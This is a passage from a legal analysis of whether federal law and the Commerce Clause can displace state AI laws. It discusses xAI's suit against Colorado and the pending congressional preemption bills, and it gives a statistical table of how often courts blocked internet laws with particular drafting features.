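Appeals courts used similar reasoning against laws in New Mexico (1999), Vermont (2003) and Virginia (2004). In the Vermont case the Second Circuit predicted that courts would soon treat the internet as a subject needing a single national rule. But in all three cases the judges also found a First Amendment violation, so the states would have lost anyway.

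The prediction was wrong. New York's highest court upheld a related ban on luring children online in 2000, reasoning that nobody has a legitimate commercial interest in doing so. Goldsmith and Sykes (2001), in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, pointed out that state laws routinely affect business elsewhere, and that websites would increasingly be able to locate their visitors.

### Spam

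Washington State's 1998 commercial e-mail law banned misleading subject lines and false information about a message's origin. It covered messages sent from a computer in Washington, or to an address that the sender knew or had reason to know belonged to a Washington resident. Jason Heckel, who lived in Oregon, sent between 100,000 and a million messages a week to sell a $39.95 booklet on making money online, some with the subject line "Did I get the right email address?" The state sued him, and a trial judge dismissed the case on Commerce Clause grounds.

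The state supreme court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Washington v. Heckel* (2001). It found that deceptive bulk e-mail imposed costs on internet providers and users, while the law required only that senders be truthful. Other states had passed spam laws too, but the justices saw no conflict among them, because no state would require a misleading subject line. Senders could also check a registry of Washington addresses, so Heckel could find out which rules applied to a message. Preska thought web publishers had no way to do this.

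*Heckel* suggests that the number of state laws matters less than whether a business can obey them all at once. If several states each require a safety plan, a developer can comply by writing one plan that meets the strictest requirements. Its challenge to the laws would be much stronger if one state required it to publish a test result that another required it to keep secret.

### Pork

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned California's Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in cages too small to turn around in. California accounts for about 13 percent of the country's pork consumption but raises very few pigs, so farmers in other states bore nearly all the cost of changing their barns. The producers estimated that compliance would raise farm costs by 9.2 percent. They conceded that the law did not discriminate against out-of-state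 producers but argued that in practice it controlled farming in other states.

All nine justices rejected the idea that this effect makes a law almost automatically invalid. Justice Gorsuch explained that the states in the liquor cases had tied their prices to those charged in other states, which gave local buyers or sellers an advantage. He wrote that many ordinary state laws affect behavior elsewhere, and that companies that sell in several states "must normally comply with the laws of those various States."

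The producers also lost under *Pike*, but by only one vote, and the justices who ruled against them disagreed about why. Six justices wanted to keep the balancing test. Five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate trade. One of those five, Justice Barrett, voted for California because she thought judges cannot weigh money against animal welfare. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan accepted balancing but saw no substantial burden.

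An AI developer would therefore probably need to persuade Sotomayor or Kagan that a safety statute imposes a heavier burden than Proposition 12 did. That would be difficult, because the companies are far richer than hog farmers and compliance consists mostly of testing and documentation that several of them already do. Barrett would have at least as much trouble weighing compliance costs against the chance of a mass-casualty attack.

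Two other arguments remain available after *Ross*. Gorsuch distinguished that case from older ones about state rules that obstructed trucks and trains, and from cases about laws that directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit relied on earlier cases about liquor prices when it kept a Minnesota law on generic drug prices blocked, because the law reached sales between companies outside Minnesota.

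### What remains of the patchwork objection

Although many supporters of federal preemption are Republicans, Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, made one of the clearest early statements of the patchwork objection. When he signed the state's original AI act in 2024, he wrote that state regulation "in a patchwork across the country" could hamper innovation and competition, a passage xAI quotes in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against Colorado. In his December 2025 order, President Trump predicted "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that would be hardest on start-ups, according to the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the memo that set up the task force. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, develop the legal argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of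 AI*. They would have states police harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave model development mostly to Congress.

The best reason to treat models differently from websites is that a developer trains one model for the whole country. Goldsmith and Volokh (2023) argue in *State Regulation of Online Behavior* that websites can now detect where users are and apply each state's rules only to its residents, which removes much of the basis for *Pataki*. A developer can also block users in Illinois, but training a separate frontier model for Illinois would be expensive. One state's rule about training therefore affects the model used in every state, and if two states required incompatible training methods, the developer would face the same kind of conflict that truckers faced over mudguards.

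*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes the transparency provisions in New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws as substantially identical to California's. The laws cover only the largest developers, so they also spare the start-ups that Trump's order was meant to help. A court weighing burdens under *Pike* would consider three similar laws and give little weight to the prospect of fifty different ones until more states had acted.

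Some frontier statutes are more vulnerable to a Commerce Clause challenge than others. Several of the main developers are based in California, so SB 53 mostly regulates companies at home. New York and Illinois regulate developers based elsewhere, and only Illinois also requires an outside audit of them. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, has been unusually strict about state regulation of out-of-state companies. In *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), it struck down Indiana's rules for makers of vaping liquid as applied to out-of-state factories, because they dictated how those factories operated, including their sinks and their contracts with security firms. An Illinois audit of a California developer's safety practices looks somewhat similar. *Ross* probably undermines much of *Legato*, since Proposition 12 also dictated how out-of-state producers worked, but a developer would certainly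 cite *Legato*.

The Commerce Clause is a weak argument against the current statutes but could become a stronger one if states adopt conflicting rules. It would also be a strong argument against a statute that applied to a model its developer had never offered to anyone in the state.

### How federal law displaces state law

Express preemption occurs when Congress writes a clause that overrides state law. A simple example is the CAN-SPAM Act, which Congress passed in 2003, two years after *Heckel*. The Act overrides state laws that expressly regulate commercial e-mail but spares those that prohibit falsity or deception, so Washington's ban on misleading subject lines could largely survive.

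Courts can also find that Congress displaced state law without saying so, which is called implied preemption. Sometimes Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, as with the registration of foreign nationals or the safety of nuclear reactors. In other cases a company can't obey both the state and federal laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit that would in effect have required airbags in all cars of that era, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraints.

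Congress has passed no comparable safety law for frontier models. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A developer arguing for implied preemption would therefore have to show that the state law conflicts with a federal law written for some other purpose, and a state law does not conflict with a federal one merely because it requires more.

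Section 230 is the best-known express preemption clause for the internet. It bars liability under any state law that is "inconsistent with this section," and its main rule is that an online service may not be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone had posted fake advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received many threats and sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the suit because deciding whether to remove a post is what a publisher does.

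Judges have used Section 230's preemption clause against state statutes. In 2012 and 2013 they blocked laws in Washington, Tennessee and New Jersey that made it a crime for a site to publish certain sexual advertisements involving minors, and in 2025 a judge applied the clause against AB 2655, California's law on election deepfakes. Congress can also narrow Section 230's protection, as it did in 2018 when it amended the law to allow some state prosecutions over sex trafficking.

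Section 230 doesn't protect a service from every rule that affects its business. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a city ordinance that forbade home-rental sites to process bookings for unlicensed properties. The sites could comply without reviewing or removing any listing, so the city was regulating their transactions rather than their role as publishers.

A duty to test a model or secure its weights is even further from publishing other people's posts. Section 230 also protects only information that comes from someone else, and it treats anyone who helps create information, "in whole or in part," as a provider of it. Justice Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 argument that a program that writes its own text would fall outside the protection. Appeals courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers chatbots. A ruling that it does would help developers mainly against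 lawsuits over what a chatbot told someone and would be of little use against the frontier statutes.

### Why an executive order is not enough

Preemption comes from valid federal law, and a president cannot make law by announcing a policy. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply with an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that Texas could ignore his memorandum because Congress had not made the ruling binding. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court rejected the argument that a state prosecution was preempted because it might upset federal enforcement priorities. Justice Alito wrote that the Constitution gives priority to federal laws, not to the "preferences of federal officers."

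Foreign affairs are a partial exception. In 2003 the Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with agreements that the president had made with Germany and other countries. If a president signed an agreement with other countries on frontier AI, the federal government might argue that it also overrides state laws that interfere with it. The safety accord that AI executives signed with Trump on September 29, 2026, would not support that argument, because it consists of voluntary commitments by companies.

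A federal agency can preempt state law through regulation, but only on subjects that Congress has authorized it to regulate. In his December 2025 order, Trump therefore told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. He also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices would preempt state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful output.

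The FCC has tried to preempt state law before. When it repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from favoring some websites over others, it also declared that states could not adopt their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit threw out that declaration because the FCC had given up the authority it would have needed to make it. The Ninth Circuit later let California enforce its own net neutrality law, and the Second Circuit upheld a New York law capping the price of broadband for poor households. The Ninth and Second Circuits would also hear challenges to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and the FCC has a weaker claim to authority over AI developers than over internet providers.

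The order also directs the Commerce Department to restrict access to billions of dollars in broadband funds for states that keep "onerous" AI laws, S&P Global reported. That could persuade a legislature to repeal a statute, but it would not make the statute unenforceable. A state that lost its funds could also sue. In the library filtering case, Congress wrote the funding condition into law, whereas here the president would be adding one to a program that Congress created for another purpose.

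### The Colorado case

Colorado's law was the only state AI law that the order singled out, and it was the Justice Department's first target. The original act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It required developers to take reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination" and to disclose the risks of it to the public, their customers and the attorney general. Violations could cost $20,000 each. xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, and its complaint quotes him as calling the bill "really problematic" in August 2025.

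Besides its speech claims, xAI argued that the act was too vague and that it denied equal protection by exempting discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination."

xAI's Commerce Clause claim came in two parts. It said the act regulated development that took place entirely outside Colorado, where it has no offices, and that the burden on trade far outweighed any local benefit. *Ross* is a serious obstacle to both, since California's pork law also governed production elsewhere. But the act protected any Colorado resident, wherever that person was when the AI system was used. If a Texas employer used Grok to reject a Coloradan for a job in Texas, Colorado would arguably be regulating a transaction outside its borders, and xAI could have relied on what *Ross* left standing. A frontier statute can avoid this problem by applying only to developers that offer their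 models in the state.

The Justice Department entered the case in April 2026, in what the law firm Proskauer (2026) noted appeared to be the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department complained that Colorado was forcing AI models to produce false or ideological results, but its own legal claim rested on equal protection. It argued that developers could prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race and sex into account, and that the diversity exemption authorized open discrimination. Although the task force's memo lists interstate commerce as its first ground for challenging state laws, the department left that argument to xAI.

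The Justice Department's choice to argue equal protection was partly procedural. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the government join the case on the day it asked, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies its public importance. Frontier statutes deal with safety plans and incident reports, which raise no question of racial or sex discrimination, so the department could not use that route against them. It would have to ask a judge's permission to join someone else's suit, or file its own and show that the state law burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with federal law.

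The case is still pending. Under the agreed order that paused it, Colorado may not enforce the original act, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, for conduct that occurs before 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to make that request. The attorney general had still only proposed those rules in the fall, when business groups asked him to reconsider the tight schedule, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. As of mid-November, the docket showed no further activity except a lawyer's withdrawal.

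SB 26-189, which Colorado passed in May to replace its AI law, drops the "high-risk" category and the heavier governance duties, according to *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon. A court order stops Colorado from enforcing its AI law and will probably keep it from enforcing the replacement for some time after that takes effect in January. Because the state agreed to the order, the order doesn't show how a judge would rule on any of the claims.

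*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a new Trump administration proposal aimed at state AI laws still singled out Colorado's old law, which the state had repealed two months earlier.

### No suit against a frontier statute

No one appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 as of early December 2026. The Justice Department's other known intervention in a state AI case concerned Minnesota's nudification ban. In August, the department filed a statement arguing that the ban went further than federal law and warning about a patchwork of state laws, but it did not ask the judge for an injunction, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*.

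The administration has also become more worried about frontier models. Bullock dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Officials began to discuss licensing models before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. After such steps, the administration would look inconsistent if it argued in court that a state's request for safety reports was an intolerable burden on the industry. It could still argue that only the federal government should make such decisions.

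### What Congress may do

Congress can end the dispute over any state AI law by passing a law of its own. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. Senate Republicans tied the ban to broadband money, and two of them, Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, briefly agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on subjects such as child safety. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and moved to delete the ban, which the Senate did on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

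The lopsided vote overstates senators' opposition to preemption, since several who had supported the freeze voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. The freeze offered states nothing in exchange for their laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would preempt state laws imposing "undue burdens" while preserving some state authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The proposals since then have paired preemption with federal duties.

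| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What it would put in their place | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House freeze (May 2025) | Most laws aimed at AI, for ten years | Nothing | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports and audits | Discussion draft |
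| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | A narrower group; a later revision would keep stronger state laws | Similar duties, graded by the developer's size | In House committees |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | State AI laws | Federal power over unsafe models | Draft |

The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA), defines "development" to include training a model, fine-tuning it, and deciding before release whether it meets safety thresholds. It exempts generally applicable laws and "post-deployment activities" from preemption. Some commentators thought the preemption clause would displace only the three frontier statutes and any similar later ones.

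Bullock argues that the clause would go much further. Congress has never used the phrase "specifically regulating" in a preemption clause, so judges would have to look at how courts have read similar clauses. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court held that the sales ban was preempted because it in effect regulated slaughterhouse operations. By the same logic, a state law that a developer could obey only by changing how it trains a model would be preempted, even if the text mentioned only the finished product. Bullock thinks the clause would almost certainly displace AB 2013, Colorado's replacement act, and a Texas ban on developing AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material. Displacing AB 2013 could make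 xAI's appeal pointless. The clause might also preempt many states' laws on chatbots and children.

He still has mixed views of the trade. He considers the draft's federal rules the best yet proposed, because Commerce could set minimum standards for safety frameworks and license auditors better than any state agency could. He notes that a bare-bones document is enough for xAI to comply with SB 53. But the freeze would stop states from passing stronger laws between 2027 and 2029, when AI systems will be more capable and Congress may not have acted again. He concludes that the draft would do more harm than good as written, and that a narrower version should pass.

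Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set uniform standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and risk assessments to avoid a patchwork. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. A revision in November would preserve state laws that are stronger than the federal one.

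That last change would turn the federal standard from a ceiling into a floor, so a developer could no longer argue that Illinois's audits conflict with federal law just because they are stricter. It might also defeat a Commerce Clause challenge, because Congress has power over interstate commerce and can allow states to burden it in ways that courts would otherwise forbid. But the Supreme Court requires that permission to be "unmistakably clear," and a clause saying only that the act does not preempt stronger state laws might not be enough. Sponsors who wanted to protect state laws fully would have to write that states may impose those duties even if they burden interstate commerce.

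The Constitution also limits how Congress can override state law. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to legalize sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and businesses but may not give orders to state legislatures. A federal law that only froze state AI laws would invite the same objection, though the government could answer that the freeze gives developers a right to be free of state rules. The bills that place duties on developers are much safer.

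None of these proposals is likely to become law in its present form. Bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them after Democrats, who won the November elections, take control. Democrats have been more skeptical of broad preemption, and a Democratic commission on AI in the House said the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment." But three of the FRONTIER Act's six original sponsors are Democrats. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of President Trump, who wants to displace state laws. A compromise would probably replace the three frontier statutes with similar federal duties, or set a federal minimum that states could exceed. Trump could veto a federal minimum if he thought it left too much to the states, which would leave the three statutes in force.

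## Which drafting features went with invalidation

The cases so far suggest that some kinds of wording hurt a law in court more than others, but a few memorable defeats can mislead. So the table below lists 34 internet laws, or separable parts of them, that courts reviewed between 1996 and 2026, and marks each for eight features that judges or challengers often criticize. As of early December 2026, 22 of the 34 (65 percent) are blocked.

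### The laws and their features

The table covers laws that regulate what people or companies post, see or disclose online or with AI, or who may use an online service. To be included, a law must also have been challenged as unconstitutional or preempted, and a judge must have given a view on whether the challenge would succeed. Rulings only on delay or standing do not count. Parts of one law have separate rows only if courts treated them differently. The table leaves out state laws that copy another law's wording, amendments to a listed law, copyright laws, and laws aimed at one company, such as the TikTok law.

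| Code | Feature | When a law gets the mark |
|---|---|---|
| T | Scope set by topic or viewpoint | The text covers or exempts speech, or sites, because of their subject or message |
| V | Undefined key terms | A judge found an important term too unclear |
| C | Criminal penalties | Violators could be prosecuted |
| A | Burden on adults | Adults must prove their age, ask permission or lose access |
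| O | Compelled opinion | Companies must give a judgment or a contested official message |
| E | Exemptions that undercut the purpose | A judge said exemptions or gaps defeated the law's aim |
| M | Motive to change speech | Legislators or the governor said they wanted to change or stop certain lawful speech |
| N | No answer on milder alternatives | A judge said the government had not ruled out a less restrictive measure |

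Marks V, E and N count even if a higher court later disagreed. Otherwise only losing laws would have them.

| Law (year passed) | First ruling | Latest ruling | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Decency Act (1996) | Blocked 1996 | Blocked 1997 | T V C A N |
| New York's copy of it (1996) | Blocked 1997 | Blocked 1997 | T C A |
| COPA (1998) | Blocked 1999 | Blocked 2009 | T V C A E N |
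| Washington spam law (1998) | Blocked 2000 | In force 2001 | none |
| Library filtering (2000) | Blocked 2002 | In force 2003 | T A N |
| North Carolina ban on sex offenders using social media (2008) | In force 2011 | Blocked 2017 | V C A N |
| Florida moderation law (2021) | Blocked 2021 | Blocked 2026 | T V E M |
| Texas moderation law (2021) | Blocked 2021 | Blocked 2024 | T V M |
| California AB 587 reports (2022) | In force 2023 | Blocked 2025 | T O N |
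| California design code: risk reports, data rules (2022) | Blocked 2023 | Blocked 2026 | T V O N |
| California design code: age estimates (2022) | Blocked 2023 | In force 2026 | T A |
| Texas pornography law: age checks (2023) | Blocked 2023 | In force 2025 | T A E N |
| Texas pornography law: health warnings (2023) | Blocked 2023 | Blocked 2024 | T O N |
| Texas HB 18: filtering (2023) | Blocked 2024 | Blocked 2026 | T V |
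| Texas HB 18: advertising (2023) | Blocked 2025 | In force 2026 | T |
| Arkansas Act 689, age checks (2023) | Blocked 2023 | Blocked 2025 | T V A E |
| Ohio parental consent (2023) | Blocked 2024 | In force 2026 | T V E N |
| Louisiana parental consent (2023) | Blocked 2025 | Blocked 2025 | T A N |
| Mississippi parental consent (2024) | Blocked 2024 | In force 2025 | T A |
| Georgia parental consent (2024) | Blocked 2025 | In force 2026 | T V A |
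| Florida HB 3, accounts (2024) | Blocked 2025 | In force 2026 | A |
| Utah minors' accounts (2024) | Blocked 2024 | Blocked 2024 | A |
| California SB 976: feeds (2024) | In force 2024 | In force 2026 | none |
| California SB 976: like counts (2024) | In force 2024 | Blocked 2025 | T N |
| California AB 2839, deepfakes (2024) | Blocked 2024 | Blocked 2025 | T V E M N |
| California AB 2655, deepfakes (2024) | Blocked 2025 | Blocked 2025 | T |
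| California AB 2013, training data (2024) | In force 2026 | In force 2026 | none |
| Hawaii deepfake law (2024) | Blocked 2026 | Blocked 2026 | T C |
| Colorado social media warnings (2024) | Blocked 2025 | Blocked 2025 | O N |
| Virginia one-hour limit (2025) | Blocked 2026 | Blocked 2026 | T A |
| Arkansas Act 901, harmful design (2025) | Blocked 2025 | Blocked 2025 | T E N |
| Nebraska parental consent (2025) | Blocked 2026 | Blocked 2026 | T A |
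| Texas app-store law (2025) | Blocked 2025 | In force 2026 | A |
| Montana AI election ads (2025) | Blocked 2026 | Blocked 2026 | T |

The Florida and Texas moderation laws count as blocked because *Moody* set aside only the appeals courts' judgments, leaving the trial judges' injunctions in place. In June 2026, the judge in the Florida case denied both sides' requests for judgment and scheduled a trial for February 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service.

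### Rates by feature

| Feature | Laws with it | Blocked | Share blocked | Share blocked without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled opinion | 4 | 4 | 100% | 60% |
| Criminal penalties | 5 | 5 | 100% | 59% |
| Motive to change speech | 3 | 3 | 100% | 61% |
| Undefined key terms | 11 | 9 | 82% | 57% |
| No answer on milder alternatives | 14 | 11 | 79% | 55% |
| Topic or viewpoint | 26 | 19 | 73% | 38% |
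| Exemptions that undercut the purpose | 7 | 5 | 71% | 63% |
| Burden on adults | 16 | 9 | 56% | 72% |

Each perfect score is based on three to five laws. Burdens on adults probably did the most damage to the CDA and COPA, yet laws that impose them are now less likely to be blocked than the others, because states have won several recent appeals over age checks.

Among features shared by more than five laws, topic-based scope has the widest gap in invalidation rates between laws with and without it, so it is the best one to examine in detail.

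| | Blocked | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope set by topic or viewpoint | 19 | 7 | 26 |
| Other laws | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 34 |

A likelihood ratio measures how much more common a feature is among blocked laws than among laws in force. Of the 22 blocked laws, 19 have a topic-based scope (86 percent), compared with 7 of the 12 in force (58 percent), so the ratio is 0.86 ÷ 0.58, or about 1.5. Across all the laws in the table, the odds of being blocked are 22 to 12, or 1.8 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives 2.7 to 1 for a topic-based law, equivalent to the 73 percent in the table. For laws without a topic-based scope, the ratio is about 0.33, which lowers the odds to 0.6 to 1, or 38 percent.

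Raw shares are unreliable in small groups. All five criminal laws were blocked, but that does not make it certain that a sixth would be. A standard correction adds one imaginary blocked law and one imaginary surviving law to each group, so that *k* blocked laws out of *n* give an estimate of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for the chance that the next law is blocked. The estimate is 86 percent (6/7) for criminal laws, 71 percent (20/28) for topic-based laws, and 40 percent (4/10) for the others.

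The uncertainty is large. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate lies between 54 and 86 percent for topic-based laws, and between 14 and 70 percent for the others. If topic made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 8 percent of the time.

The link between topic-based drafting and invalidation looks stronger in light of the courts' reasons than it does from the counts alone. Of the seven topic-based laws in force, only two survived because a majority of the Supreme Court found them valid. Those two, on library filters and age checks for pornography, both concern sexual material that minors have no right to see. Four others, including Ohio's, survived because the challenger lacked standing or had not proved enough. The seventh, Mississippi's, is in force under an unexplained order.

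### Before and after *Paxton*

Just before the *Paxton* decision in June 2025, judges had ruled on 24 of the 34 laws, and 21 of those (88 percent) were blocked, counting California's feed rules, which were on hold during an appeal. Seven of the 21 have since come back into force, and none of the other three has been blocked, so 58 percent of this group is now blocked. Judges have ruled on ten more laws since *Paxton*, and eight are blocked.

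Trial judges have hardly changed how they rule. They initially blocked nine of those ten new laws, all except California's training-data law. The shift came in the appeals courts, which have ruled on eleven of the laws in the table since *Paxton* and let the state enforce eight. But five of those eight rulings rested on standing or a thin factual record, so *Moody* probably explains more of the shift than *Paxton* does.

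In Georgia's case, for example, the Eleventh Circuit held that NetChoice had not supplied the evidence that *Moody* requires. NetChoice had named nine sites that the law covered, including Reddit and Pinterest, but had not named all of its own affected members. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that his court had "learned the facial-challenge lesson the hard way" in *Moody*, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). The appeals court also threw out the trial judge's finding that the phrase "commercially reasonable" was too vague, because NetChoice had never made that argument. It held that Section 230 did not displace the law's limits on advertising to minors, because those limits govern the platforms' own conduct.

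A day earlier, the same court had ruled 3–0 for Florida, and there it did discuss the merits. It thought HB 3 was probably content-neutral and did not burden much more speech than necessary, according to White's *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law* (2026), an Associated Press report. The law covers only platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with features such as infinite scroll. The trial judge had also applied intermediate scrutiny but called the law "an extraordinarily blunt instrument." The most useful drafting lesson in this group is probably that Florida's definition refers to platform features and never to the subject matter of speech.

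Utah's law shows the limits of that lesson. Its definition had no exemptions for subjects such as news or sport, but in September 2024 a trial judge still found it content-based because it singled out sites where people "interact socially." The state's appeal to the Tenth Circuit is pending. The Eleventh Circuit has since taken the opposite view of a similar definition in Florida's law, so the Utah ruling is vulnerable.

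Virginia's law limited users under 16 to an hour a day on each social media service unless a parent changed the limit, but it exempted some services by subject: those consisting mainly of news, sports, entertainment or online shopping. A judge blocked it on February 27, 2026, and Virginia appealed, according to NetChoice. Louisiana's consent law, which a judge permanently blocked in December 2025, also banned most targeted advertising to minors. The judge doubted that such advertising had been shown to harm minors, and thought the state could have let them opt out instead.

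Arkansas has had three of these laws blocked. Act 689, its age-check law, has been permanently blocked since March 2025. Act 901 made platforms liable for designs that they knew, or should have known, would lead users to buy drugs, develop eating disorders, attempt suicide or become addicted. The judge thought the state could probably ban infinite scroll, since a "load more" button gives users the same speech. He blocked the act in December 2025 because the other parts would make platforms suppress lawful posts that might harm unusually vulnerable people. NetChoice records that in April 2026 he also blocked Act 900, which required a dashboard for parents. He found this duty too burdensome even under *Zauderer*, because a platform would have to identify every minor who visited in order to build the dashboard.

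Two states have avoided a ruling on the merits. In Tennessee, a trial judge refused in June 2025 to block a parental-consent law because NetChoice had not shown irreparable harm. An appeals court revived NetChoice's request in late August 2026, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026). Maryland's design code, which limits how online services use children's data, is also in force. In November 2025, a judge refused to dismiss NetChoice's challenge to it, finding only that the claim was plausible enough to proceed.

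California has done better on feeds. In the suits that Meta and others filed over SB 976, a trial judge refused in August 2026 to protect their personalized feeds. He found that the companies were relying on a model's predictions of what would keep users engaged rather than choosing what would interest them. That reasoning matters to AI developers because it treats a statistical prediction as something other than the company's own speech.

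### Checking the count

In the table, 29 of 34 first rulings (85 percent) went against the law, and published tallies also suggest that challengers usually win at first. The Congressional Research Service's August 2026 review found that most trial courts had sided with challengers to laws restricting minors' access to social media. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* counted ten NetChoice suits in August 2025 and reported that lower courts had mostly ruled in NetChoice's favor. NetChoice (2025) counted four permanent injunctions and ten new cases that year.

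NetChoice's pages need checking. On its Ohio page, NetChoice says that the Sixth Circuit vacated a "preliminary injunction," but the injunction was permanent, which made the loss bigger. *2025 State Landscape Online Safety* (2025), from CCIA, a trade association that sues alongside NetChoice, does list defeats, including those in Florida and Tennessee. The states' side does not seem to publish a comparable tally, which is unfortunate because recent developments have mostly favored attorneys general.

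The table is incomplete. It omits seven laws that courts blocked: three more state copies of the CDA, three state laws on sexual advertisements, and a California law that stopped a film database from publishing actors' ages. It also omits a 2018 federal law on sex-trafficking sites, which an appeals court upheld in 2023. Four more laws are left out because no judge has given a reasoned view of the challenge: Tennessee's and Maryland's, Minnesota's election deepfake law, and Minnesota's ban on nudification tools. An appeals court has halted the nudification ban, so eight of the twelve omitted laws are blocked. Adding all twelve would bring the total to 30 blocked out of 46, still 65 percent.

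New York's law on hateful posts is not included because its status is unsettled. A trial judge blocked it in 2023, but in June 2026 the state's highest court interpreted it narrowly, so that social media networks do not have to adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct. The Second Circuit had not yet applied that interpretation when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the case in August.

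### Why the rates are rough

The features tend to occur together. The CDA has five marks and COPA six, so their defeats count against nearly every feature. All five criminal laws also restricted speech by topic or burdened adults, so the table can't separate the effect of criminal penalties from the effects of those features. Blocked laws average about three marks each and surviving laws fewer than two. Part of that gap arises because a judge who strikes down a law usually lists its faults, while a judge who upholds one may never discuss them. The marks for topic restrictions, criminal penalties and burdens on adults are more reliable because they can mostly be read from the statute itself.

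The rows are not independent either, because NetChoice brought or joined the suits behind 18 of the 34, often with similar arguments, and judges cite one another. The judge in the Louisiana case listed eight earlier trial rulings that had blocked comparable laws. When the Eleventh Circuit changed its approach, two rows changed within two days.

Many results are also provisional. States have appealed at least seven of the 22 injunctions, including those against both Arkansas laws in the table, the Louisiana, Utah, Virginia and Colorado laws, and California's AB 2655. If the states won all of these appeals, the overall share would fall to 44 percent. If the Supreme Court took the Ohio case, its ruling could change several results in the table at once.

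The most serious distortion in the court record is that it omits laws nobody challenged. In September 2025, 18 states had laws restricting minors' use of social media, and ten of those states were in litigation over them, according to Mealey's *Status Of State Laws Monitoring Minors' Social Media Access And Related Litigation* (2025). Companies choose which laws to challenge, and presumably prefer those that cost them most or look weakest.

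Whole fields of internet law are missing for this reason. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which Congress passed in the same 1998 package as COPA, requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission has enforced the act since 2000 and recently amended its rules, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026). The CAN-SPAM Act has governed commercial e-mail since 2004. Every state requires companies to tell people when their personal data has been stolen, and no court appears to have blocked any of those laws on free speech grounds.

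Counting the 50 state breach laws and the two federal acts as survivors would reduce the blocked share from 65 percent to 26 percent. The lower figure is no more correct, because the breach laws are near copies of one another. The breach laws and the federal acts all regulate how a company handles data or sells by e-mail, and any disclosures they require are facts about the company's own conduct. A breach notice is the closest existing analogue to an AI incident report, although most breach laws require notice to the people affected, while incident reports under the frontier statutes go to the state.

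## The frontier statutes tested duty by duty

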